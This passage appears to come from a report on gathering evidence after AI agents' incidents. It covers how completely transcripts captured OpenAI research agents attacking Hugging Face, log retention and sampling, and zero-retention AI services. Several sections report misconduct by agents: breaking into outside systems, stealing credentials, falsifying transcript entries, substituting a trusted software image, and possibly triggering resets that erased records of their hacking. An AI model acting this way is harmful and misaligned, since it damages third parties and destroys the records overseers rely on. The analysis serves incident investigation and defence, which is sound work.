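These rows add up to 101. The accompanying text gives six messages, not seven, for which the investigators found the agent but not the action, so one of the smaller counts is probably too high or one message appears twice. It makes little difference to the results:

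| What was captured | Sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
| The action that wrote it | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is the most likely reading of the sample, though 95% is just inside the first interval. They also conclude that the dataset captured a bit over 90% of the activity. This fits the second interval well, but the sample alone is also consistent with 87% or 96%.

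These figures are higher than those for most of the logs described so far, but they cover only messages on the board. The investigators drew their sample from the board and found most of the transcripts by searching for it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts, and the test would not reveal this. There may have been such agents, since about 100 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts came only from OpenAI's first selection and not from the search for the board.

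Suppose the transcripts captured 93% of other actions too, and there was a 50% chance before any search that an agent had taken a particular action once. If a perfect search of the transcripts found nothing, the chance that the agent had taken it would fall to about 7%. At the lower end of the interval, with 86% captured, it would fall to 12%.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol scan them for particular kinds of behavior. They know that it missed some examples, but they did not measure how often. If, for illustration, it recognized 80% of the relevant actions, coverage would be 0.93 × 0.8, or about 0.74, and an empty search would leave a 20% probability that the action had occurred.

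### Why some activity was missing

Some of the losses came from container resets, which returned an agent's container and memory to an earlier state and erased the corresponding part of the transcript. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, so the investigators could detect the gap. Both messages in the sample affected by resets came from the same agent, which noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

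Wijk and colleagues also estimated these losses a second way. They took the resets whose length they could judge with some confidence, assumed the others were similar, and calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They believe this is too high and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment. In the sample of 100 messages, resets had erased the action behind two, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%, just short of 7.5%. This fits the lower estimate better, but the evidence is weak because both messages came from one agent.

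The resets that caused these losses came in waves over the week. Two of the largest came around midnight between July 10 and 11, a few hours before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, so the transcripts may be less complete than average for the hours when the attack was developing. The investigators also found weak evidence that the agents' own hacking had triggered some of the resets. If it did, the transcripts are more likely to be missing misconduct than routine work.

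Other transcripts ended too early. In the sample, three messages appeared 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the last entry in the corresponding agents' transcripts. A background program sent the last one, so the container must still have been running, though the agent may have stopped. The investigators do not know how many transcripts are incomplete in this way.

They also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at around 01:30 on July 12. They suspect that something external shut the agents down. A transcript records an agent's last action but not necessarily why it stopped. The system that starts and stops the agents would be a better place to look for the reason.

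The transcripts also did not record the time of each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times within the available time and computing resources. The investigators instead found places where the current time appeared in a transcript, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 90% of estimates were within about a minute. But the test overrepresented stretches with many known times, and the largest error was about nine hours.

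A one-minute error matters little in an account of the week, but it matters when matching a transcript to a victim's logs. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions for July 11, or about five a minute. If an investigator knew the time of an agent's action only to within a minute either way, about 11 recovered actions would fit on average, and many more at the busiest times, so the investigator would also have to match the content of the commands.

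Agents also left messages outside the main board, in other parts of the package server, on an outside service and in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the package server. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. When OpenAI shut down the agents' communications on July 20, it disabled 311 repositories on the server, but the investigators' copy came from one location. The 95% estimate is compatible with the 311 repositories if the agents used most of the others very little, or only after July 13.

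That copy also dates from July 20, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the package server, which would have let them edit or delete old messages. The investigators consider serious alteration unlikely because they saw agents try this earlier and fail, and thought the agents had little reason to do it later. They could not check July 19, when agents took over more of the server's surroundings, because they had no transcripts from that day. Nightly copies to a separate system would have shown whether old messages had been changed or deleted.

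At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. However, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed in the agents' records of their tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Those logs may be separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but the investigators assumed that a grader would read the same kind of transcript they had, and neither report settles which is correct.

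### Testing one finding of "no evidence"

Agents also replaced a trusted software image (a packaged program ready to run) in the package server's storage with their own version. Any other test that fetched the image by its usual name could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". OpenAI does not name the records it searched.

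The package server's request log would show a download. The server seems to have kept one, because OpenAI's chronology gives exact times and response codes for some requests that week. But an entry showing that a test had fetched the trusted image would not be enough, since tests do that in normal use. The log would also need a fingerprint of the file sent, or investigators would have to compare the time of the download with the time the image was replaced. The machines that run the tests might also have recorded which image each container started from. That would be better evidence if the record included the image's fingerprint and not just its name.

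The message board is also evidence of whether the agents got a test to load their image, which would have given them control of the program they were supposed to attack. Many agents were working on this and sharing their results, so one of them would probably have posted about it if it had worked. Wijk and colleagues never saw it succeed. They also think the plan may never have been able to work, because the tests may not have fetched the image from that storage.

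OpenAI's finding is therefore probably correct for the days when the agents were watching. The board is weaker evidence for the period after July 12, when most of them had stopped watching, because an unrelated test could have fetched the image without any agent noticing. For that week, the finding depends on logs that OpenAI has not described. OpenAI could make the claim much stronger by naming the logs, giving the dates they cover and stating whether they include file fingerprints.

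### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered, supplied all the data and could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators spent six days on its premises but could not query the research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had been adequate, the agents' use of message boards since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

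Wijk and colleagues disclose most of this. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They also report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted.

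The investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder limitation to overcome. The same model had taken part in the attack, and it produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that they could only spot-check. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious code change a harmless description. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They argue that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which seems right, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

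Hugging Face also had a large volume of logs to analyze. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. GLM-5.2 also turned out to have had no part in the intrusion. Analyzing OpenAI's transcripts again with an unrelated model would show how much the findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol.

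The investigators started from messages on OpenAI's server and looked for the matching actions in OpenAI's transcripts. They could also start from the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, draw 100 of them, and look for those in the transcripts. That sample would include agents that never used the board, and it would measure how much of the attack itself the transcripts cover. The companies would have to share sensitive records to do this, but they already compared credentials, a hostname and an account name on July 20.

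## Sampled and expired logs: looking in September for what agents did in May

Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts from one week in July, but OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts as early as May. Much of the May activity became known only in September. By then, many common services would have deleted their May logs under default settings.

### The May activity

On May 13, an agent in a training run was looking for a protein database file. It guessed that its task came from Hugging Face and searched the site with a user's access token, a credential that programs use in place of a password. OpenAI disclosed this in its August technical report and wrote that the token was already public. A log entry at Hugging Face would have shown the token owner's name, but anyone on the internet could have made the request.

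On May 26, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository there. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had traced the activity and contacted Hugging Face on May 26, log entries from May 13 would have been only 13 days old. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

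In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that the agents had done more. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, he found that agents had taken over two user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but its technical report describes only a search for one file with one token.

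The researchers stressed that they had no evidence of an actual breach in May. Reuters does not say which records Wiedermann-Moeller used. An outsider would normally see only what is public on the site, and a successful break-in might not show up there. Hugging Face's own server logs would be much better evidence, if the company still has them. It did not respond to Reuters.

### OpenAI's wider review

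On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz explain in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) that the agents had the images because OpenAI uses anonymized user data in training. Most of the images are no longer online. OpenAI declined to say whether they showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

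The people affected would presumably want to know who downloaded the images before they came down, which only the hosting companies' access logs could show. Without the posting dates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those logs are likely to exist.

The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The sites included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no evidence of unauthorized access there.

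In mid-September, a person briefed on the review put the number of incidents at roughly two dozen. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organizations. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems. OpenAI says a notice does not mean that the agents reached private information.

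OpenAI is working back through about 50 petabytes of agent logs, month by month. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow the results, and people then investigate each remaining case. The review uses about 7,000 GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. At the AWS rate in the S3 example, $0.023 per GB a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1.15 million a month, less than three days of the review. One month in, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to send more notices, some about events from months earlier.

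### What outsiders could find

Outside researchers found many of the incidents before OpenAI did, or at least before it disclosed them. The researchers relied heavily on sites that keep a public history.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* describes about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages had disappeared, but researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Those addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible because Azure has many customers, and a username such as "OpenAIResearcher" is also weak evidence because anyone could have typed it. OpenAI later acknowledged the episode.

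Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) reports close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and says Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. According to researchers cited in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), agents also flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with 2,000 packages in May and tried to steal API keys. OpenAI says those agents' tasks were benign. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realized its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity.

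In each of these cases, the agents either published something or made enough requests to show up in a public count. An agent that read one private file in May would have left nothing for these researchers to find. So the incidents known so far probably overrepresent agents that published something or made many requests.

OpenAI's review can also find quiet reads, because it starts from the agents' logs. But an organization that receives a notice will want to check it against its own records. If those have expired, it has to rely on OpenAI for an account of what happened, much as the Commerce Department had to rely on Microsoft in 2023.

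### Which logs would still have covered May 13

CNA ran the Reuters report under the title *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) on September 16, 126 days after May 13. The table applies several vendors' documented default retention periods to a log entry made on May 13. The services are examples and not necessarily ones the agents used.

| Log | Default retention | Entry from May 13 expires | Still there on September 16? |
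|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub audit log, Git events | 7 days | May 20 | No |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in logs, free license | 7 days | May 20 | No |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in logs, premium license | 30 days | June 12 | No |
| Google Cloud, default log store | 30 days | June 12 | No |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | August 11 | No |
| GitHub audit log, other events | 180 days | November 9 | Yes |
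| Microsoft Purview Audit (Standard) | 180 days | November 9 | Yes |
| Microsoft Purview Audit (Premium), main services | One year | May 13, 2027 | Yes |
| Google Cloud, required log store | 400 days | June 17, 2027 | Yes |

Five of the nine would have lost the entry. On September 16, the two 180-day logs would have held it for another 54 days, but a company that received a notice in December about May 13 would have found the entry gone from those logs too.

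Google and GitHub both keep records of reads for much less time than records of changes. Google keeps logs of administrative changes in its required store for 400 days, while Data Access logs, which include reads, go to the default store and last 30 days. GitHub, which hosts software code, keeps most audit entries for 180 days but keeps Git events, which include cloning (copying an entire repository), for only seven. If an agent adds code to a repository, the repository's history usually shows the change for years, but if it clones the repository, the seven-day audit entry may be the only trace.

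Customers can extend many of these periods or export the entries to their own storage. CloudTrail's 90 days apply only to the event history on the console. If a company has set up a trail, the log files stay in its bucket until the company deletes them.

### How long is long enough

A counterparty's log is useful only if the entry still exists when the counterparty learns that it should look. For an incident that the agent's operator discovers, the retention period R has to satisfy

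R > D + N

where D is the delay before discovery and N is the time the operator then needs to identify and notify the counterparty.

The Australian government's experience gives rough figures for both. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government bodies' websites in ways they were not authorized to. OpenAI's review found this in mid-August, and OpenAI notified the agencies between September 10 and 24. It has not given exact dates in June, so the delays are ranges:

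| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Activity to discovery (D) | 46 days | 75 days |
| Discovery to notification (N) | 26 days | 40 days |
| Total | 72 days | 115 days |

Notification accounted for about a quarter to a half of the total. With 30-day logs, the agencies would have lost every entry before OpenAI discovered the activity, but 180-day logs would have preserved them all.

With 90-day logs, the date of the notice would have mattered a lot. An agency notified on September 10 would still have had entries from June 12 onward, but one notified on September 24 would have had them only from June 26. If the activity was equally likely to have happened on any day in June, the chance that the log still covered it would have fallen from 63% to 17% in those two weeks.

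OpenAI could have avoided this loss by sending the agencies a short preliminary notice in mid-August, when a 90-day log would still have held every entry from June. The notice could have asked them to preserve their June logs while OpenAI finished investigating. Such a notice could cause needless alarm if the activity turned out to be harmless, but copying a few weeks of logs takes little work.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at a health data portal by email to a general government inbox. Log entries keep expiring while such an email sits unread. The notice should also include enough detail to search the logs, such as times, network addresses and the accounts the agents used. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, has called on leading AI companies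 to release more data about incidents that affect outside systems.

Other delays in the review were at least as long. News of the RubyGems activity in May came out on September 14, between 106 and 136 days later. By contrast, Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the 2023 intrusion 17 days after the intruders first reached its data. News can come out after discovery, so the RubyGems figure may overstate D. But the review includes only incidents that somebody has found. If others from May are still undiscovered, their delays are already longer than any of these.

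Reviewing the logs from newest to oldest increases the delay between an agent's action and its review. If OpenAI needed a month to review each month of logs, that delay would grow by two months with every month of work, because the reviewers would move back a month in the logs while another month passed. A quick first pass through all the logs to list the outside systems the agents had contacted would let OpenAI send preservation requests before the detailed review reached the oldest cases.

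On this evidence, a 90-day retention period is too short for activity that an AI company discovers in its own logs. A period of 180 days is enough for most of the cases with known dates, but it leaves little time for a review that takes many months. A one-year default would have covered all of those cases. Some laws set minimum retention periods, but not for every service an agent might use.

### How sampling works

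Even when logs are kept for a long time, an entry may be missing because many monitoring tools record only a sample of requests. These tools are meant to find slow or faulty software, and a sample is enough for that.

AWS X-Ray, for example, traces requests as they pass through the parts of an application. Its default rule records the first request in each second and 5% of any others. If an application receives one request a second or fewer, X-Ray traces them all. At 100 requests a second, it traces about six:

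1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95

An agent's request is therefore much more likely to leave a trace in the middle of the night than at the busiest time of day.

The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, also traces 5% of page loads, using the monitoring service Sentry. Each load gets a random number between 0 and 1, and Sentry traces it only if the number is below 0.05. One load of the article got 0.181, so the page's code marked it as not sampled. The site's web server may still have logged the request, but Sentry would have no trace of it.

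If a system keeps each event independently with probability p, the chance that it misses all k of an agent's requests is

(1 − p)^k

| Number of requests | All missed at p = 0.05 | All missed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 200 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

A sampled log is therefore good evidence about bulk activity but poor evidence about a single request. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent made 60 requests to a service. Finding none of them in a 5% sample lowers that probability to about 4%. If the question is whether the agent made one request, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%.

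If an agent read 40,000 files, a 5% sample of the log would contain about 2,000 of the reads. An investigator could multiply by 20 to estimate the total to within about 4%. But the sample would identify only those 2,000 files, so the company could not tell which customers' data was in the other 38,000.

An agent that opens one file of cloud credentials can do more harm than one that copies thousands of old invoices, but a 5% sample would miss that single read 95% of the time. Sampling can also hide most of a large group of agents. If 700 agents each made one request, the sample would contain about 35 of those requests, which would show that the group was active but leave no record of the other 665 agents.

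### When events are not independent

The formula holds only if the system makes a separate random choice for each event, which tracing tools usually don't do. X-Ray decides whether to record a request when the request enters the application, then passes that decision along to the other parts. If one request from an agent causes 60 calls to a database, X-Ray records either all 60 or none, so the chance of missing everything is 95%, rather than the 5% the formula gives. The chance depends on the number of separate choices, so if the 60 calls came from three requests, it would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

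Some systems sample by user or session instead. This suits developers who want to follow a whole visit, but an agent that does all its work in one session leaves either a full record or none, however many files it reads.

Rate limits can do the most harm because they make lost entries more likely when an agent is busiest. The old limit on Exchange Online's mailbox log stopped new entries for 24 hours after a burst of activity, and Kubernetes can drop entries that arrive too quickly. The log may then contain the start of a burst and nothing after it, so the formula's prediction that an agent with more requests is harder to miss may not hold.

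An investigator therefore needs to know how a system selects what to record, as well as what fraction it keeps. A "5% sample" could mean 5% of requests, users or sessions, and each could leave a different record of the same agent's actions.

### Network flow logs

Flow logs could reveal the bulk download in the earlier S3 example, but on Google Cloud they record only a sample of traffic. Google captures some of the packets, the small units in which data travels, at a rate that varies with the load on the physical machine and that customers cannot set. It combines the captured packets into one entry per connection, by default every five seconds. It then keeps half of these entries unless the customer chooses a different fraction. Google estimates the traffic it did not capture, so the amounts of data in the log are approximate.

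Suppose an agent's machine downloads 80 GB over a single connection in ten minutes. Ten minutes contains 120 five-second intervals, so the log would keep about 60 entries and would almost certainly keep at least one. A small request that fits within one interval has at most a 50% chance of leaving an entry, and less if the first stage captured none of its packets.

Google's default store keeps the flow logs for 30 days. For a small request on May 13, coverage was at most 0.5 until June 12 and zero after that. The large download would have been easy to find during the same 30 days and impossible to find afterward.

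### Recording everything or keeping it longer

A company with limited storage might have to choose between a complete log for a short time and a sample for a long time. With room for nine days of complete entries, it could instead keep a 5% sample for 180 days:

| What the company needs to find | Complete log for 9 days | 5% sample for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| One read, discovered after 5 days | Found | 5% chance |
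| One read, discovered after 126 days | Expired | 5% chance |
| 40,000 reads, discovered after 126 days | Expired | About 2,000 of them found |

With either option, the company is unlikely to find a single read from May when it looks in September. To do that, it needs a complete log and a long retention period, at least for its most sensitive files.

Cost is a better reason for sampling logs than for deleting them early. In the earlier S3 example, recording every read cost $300 a month. Recording only a 5% sample would save $285 of that, if AWS offered sampling at the same rate. Extending retention from 90 to 180 days would add only about $3 to $6 a month.

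The stronger argument against long retention is privacy. A complete log of reads also shows what every employee opened and when, and may contain secrets that nobody meant to store. At Vanderbilt, the agents' requests put one user's access key into a log that anyone could view. Keeping such a log for a year instead of a month gives an intruder 12 times as much to steal. A company can reduce this risk by removing credentials before it stores the entries and restricting who can search older ones. After 90 days, it could also delete every field except the account, file, time and network address, which would be enough to check a notice that arrived four months late.

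## Services that keep no logs: zero-retention AI services and the 2025 OpenAI preservation order

Some AI companies offer customers the option of having none of their data stored, which leaves nothing for an intruder to steal but also removes a possible source of evidence. An agent's model provider receives nearly everything the agent reads through its tools, so the provider's copy could replace a missing or altered transcript. Whether that copy exists depends on the provider, the customer's contract and the features the agent used.

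### What model providers store

As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of activity on its API, the interface through which other programs use its models, for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automated misuse checks. The Responses API, one of the main ways to call the models, also stores each response for at least 30 days by default.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. A newer page for developers, *API and data retention*, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The two statements are compatible if 30 days is an upper limit, so an investigator should request records quickly and may still find none.

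Request and response logging on Google Cloud is off unless the customer turns it on. Google caches data for up to 24 hours to speed up later answers. According to its *Abuse monitoring* page, Google may also log prompts if its automated classifiers detect suspicious activity. The consultancy IntuitionLabs says Google keeps those logs for up to 90 days.

The providers store more when they run the agent themselves. OpenAI's agents interface and Anthropic's Managed Agents keep data until the customer deletes it, and Google's Deep Research agent keeps prompts and session data for seven days. Zero data retention covers none of these products, so an agent that operates under it usually runs in the customer's own harness.

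### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any instruction to store a response. Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it returns an answer. Each company must approve a customer for the arrangement. To get zero retention from Google, customers must change several settings themselves and avoid certain features. For example, if a model uses Google Search to check its answers, Google stores the queries for up to three days, and customers cannot turn this off.

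Zero-retention services still keep some content. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. An agent attacking another company's system is more likely to be flagged than one summarizing invoices, so the exception for flagged sessions could preserve some of the most useful evidence. But an agent that quietly read one file would probably not be flagged.

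Customers can also lose zero-data-retention coverage by accident. Anthropic does not block features outside the arrangement, so an agent that runs code in Anthropic's hosted containers can leave data there for up to 30 days. The arrangement applies to an organization, so Anthropic does not treat a Claude Code session as covered if the developer signs in with a personal account. An investigator who is told that a company has zero data retention should therefore ask which account, model and features the agent was using that day.

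Usage records are separate from content. OpenAI's "system data" category includes account and billing information and usage statistics, but no prompts or responses. Under zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. These records might show that an account was active and roughly how much it sent.

Suppose an investigator suspects that an agent sent its model a customer database of 500,000 tokens. If the usage statistics show that the account sent only 60,000 tokens that day, the agent did not send the whole database. If they show 2 million, it may have, but a long coding session could also produce that total.

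Zero data retention can also prevent a backup of the agent's local transcripts. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organizations access to records of their members' activity, can capture Claude Code sessions from employees' machines. Anthropic keeps those transcripts for six years by default, compared with 30 days on the machine. The API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention, so the only full transcript may be the one on the machine, which the agent can edit.

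### The order to stop deleting

A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as one did to OpenAI in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar suits. They wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve every conversation. The publishers asked again in May, arguing that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations.

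On May 13, 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. Wang noted that OpenAI had not told her whether it would set this data aside without an order.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected:

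| Service | Did OpenAI have to preserve the data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API with standard retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI had not stored any |

Wang clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. API customers with zero data retention did not need this clarification.

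In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order overrode its users' privacy choices and that complying in full would take months of engineering work. It also argued that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were enough to sample from. The publishers theorized that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats to hide what they had done. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this, and that API customers could not delete individual logs anyway.

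District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. The same reasoning applies to agents. If an operator can choose which sessions to delete, the remaining sessions may not be representative, and sampling more of them would not correct this.

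The parties later agreed to end the duty as of September 26, 2025. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the data comes from. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the stored data came from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not handing the data to the Times or the court at that time.

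### What the order could not recover

The stored data probably begins in April, a month before the order, because of OpenAI's 30-day deletion period. Data due for deletion after May 13 still existed when the order arrived. For an agent that used OpenAI's API, and assuming OpenAI kept each request for the full 30 days, the order would have worked like this:

| Request | Normal deletion date | Effect of the order |
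|---|---|---|
| April 1, standard retention | May 1 | None, because the data was already gone |
| April 20, standard retention | May 20 | Preserved |
| June 10, standard retention | July 10 | Preserved |
| June 10, zero data retention | Never stored | None |

A counterparty that discovers damage from an agent faces the same limit. A court order or preservation letter can save whatever content remains when it arrives, which is at most about a month's worth for a standard API customer.

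The publishers eventually got conversations, but not the ones set aside under the order. The law firm Anderson Kill describes a sample of 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes deleted and temporary chats. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

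In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that the deletions continued after the court's preservation order. OpenAI had earlier denied destroying any data in response to the lawsuit. It responded by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

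The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. This would count the missing logs against OpenAI, but nobody would learn what the conversations contained. The remedy would also be harder to win against a service with zero data retention. The federal rule behind it covers data lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and a service that never stored the data can argue that it didn't lose any.

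### The search at Mullvad

Police met a similar problem at Mullvad, a Swedish VPN provider. A VPN provider routes its customers' internet traffic through its own servers, so the sites they visit receive the provider's address instead of theirs. Mullvad reports that on April 18, 2023, at least six officers came to its Gothenburg office with a search warrant, intending to seize computers with customer data. Mullvad told them that no such data existed and showed them how its service worked. After consulting the prosecutor, the officers left without taking anything.

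Sweden's prosecution authority told Mullvad that the search arose from legal cooperation with Germany, but withheld the records of the search as confidential. The claim that the police left with nothing therefore rests on Mullvad's word. It is plausible, because Mullvad made it publicly and named the police unit, which could have contradicted it.

Mullvad also argued that the search had no legal basis. It says Swedish law does not require it to collect data about its users' online activity, and allows police to search the premises of someone who is not a suspect only if they can reasonably expect to find relevant evidence. If Mullvad is right, keeping no logs can protect a company from the search itself.

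When a provider keeps no logs, investigators have to rely on records from either end of the connection. In the AWS break-in that tecRacer investigated, the intruder's IP address belonged to a commercial VPN. If that VPN kept no logs, it could not have identified the customer, but the AWS account still had log entries showing which keys the intruder used and when.

### An agent whose connections leave no log

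Suppose an agent on a company laptop uses a model with zero data retention, queries a database through a tool server that keeps no logs, and sends a file to an outside storage service through a temporary relay. A relay is a server that passes data between two others, and OpenAI's agents used relay and paste services during the July 2026 intrusion. Each connection has another end where an investigator can look:

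| Service without a log | Where else to look | What those records could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Harness transcript | What the agent read, requested and received |
| Model provider | Usage and billing data | That the account was active, and how much it sent |
| Tool server | Database log | The query and its time, under the tool server's login |
| Relay | Company's network log | When data left for the relay, and how much |
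| Relay | Storage service's log | When the file arrived, its size and the account that received it |

If the transcript is intact, the missing logs matter little for most questions. If it is gone, the model provider cannot replace it.

If the tool server uses one database login for all its customers, the database log will not show whose agent sent the query. The model provider might hold a copy of the exchange. When an agent uses Anthropic's connector for such servers, zero data retention does not apply, and Anthropic keeps data under its standard policy. OpenAI notes that outside tool servers follow their own retention policies, so a customer's arrangement with OpenAI does not apply to them.

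For the relay, an investigator can try to match what went in with what came out. Suppose the company's log shows 80 MB leaving for the relay at 14:02, and two seconds later the storage service received a file of about that size from the relay's address. If the relay starts 600 transfers an hour for its various users, the number starting within five seconds either way by chance is

600 ÷ 3,600 × 10 ≈ 1.7

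A match on time alone is therefore weak evidence. But if only one transfer in 100 is close to 80 MB, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.017, so a match on both time and size is strong evidence that the two logs describe the same file. Investigators could still see what was in the file only if the storage service kept it. If both companies' logs have expired, they can't make the comparison at all.

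### Whether agents should run without logs

Customers have good reasons to want zero data retention. Hospitals, banks and law firms may owe their own clients confidentiality, and each extra copy of a document could be stolen. Data-protection law often favors limiting retention too. As the law lecturer Ryan Kriger put it in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

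The preservation order is a reason to store less. People who had deleted private chats could no longer rely on OpenAI to erase them, because of a lawsuit they were not part of. OpenAI argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims, which would leave at most six relevant conversations in every 100,000. OpenAI had an interest in making the order look excessive, but a rule that preserves everything will always preserve mostly irrelevant material.

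These arguments are weaker for agents that can act. When someone asks a chatbot about an illness, the conversation mainly concerns that person, who can reasonably choose to have it deleted. When an agent deletes a counterparty's files, the counterparty bears the harm but never agreed to the contract under which the evidence disappeared. Confidentiality is also mostly a reason to protect the text of documents and prompts, and a much weaker reason to keep no record of when an agent contacted an outside system.

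Model providers have also begun to limit zero data retention, in their case because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and Anthropic records any reviewer's access in a log that the reviewer cannot change.

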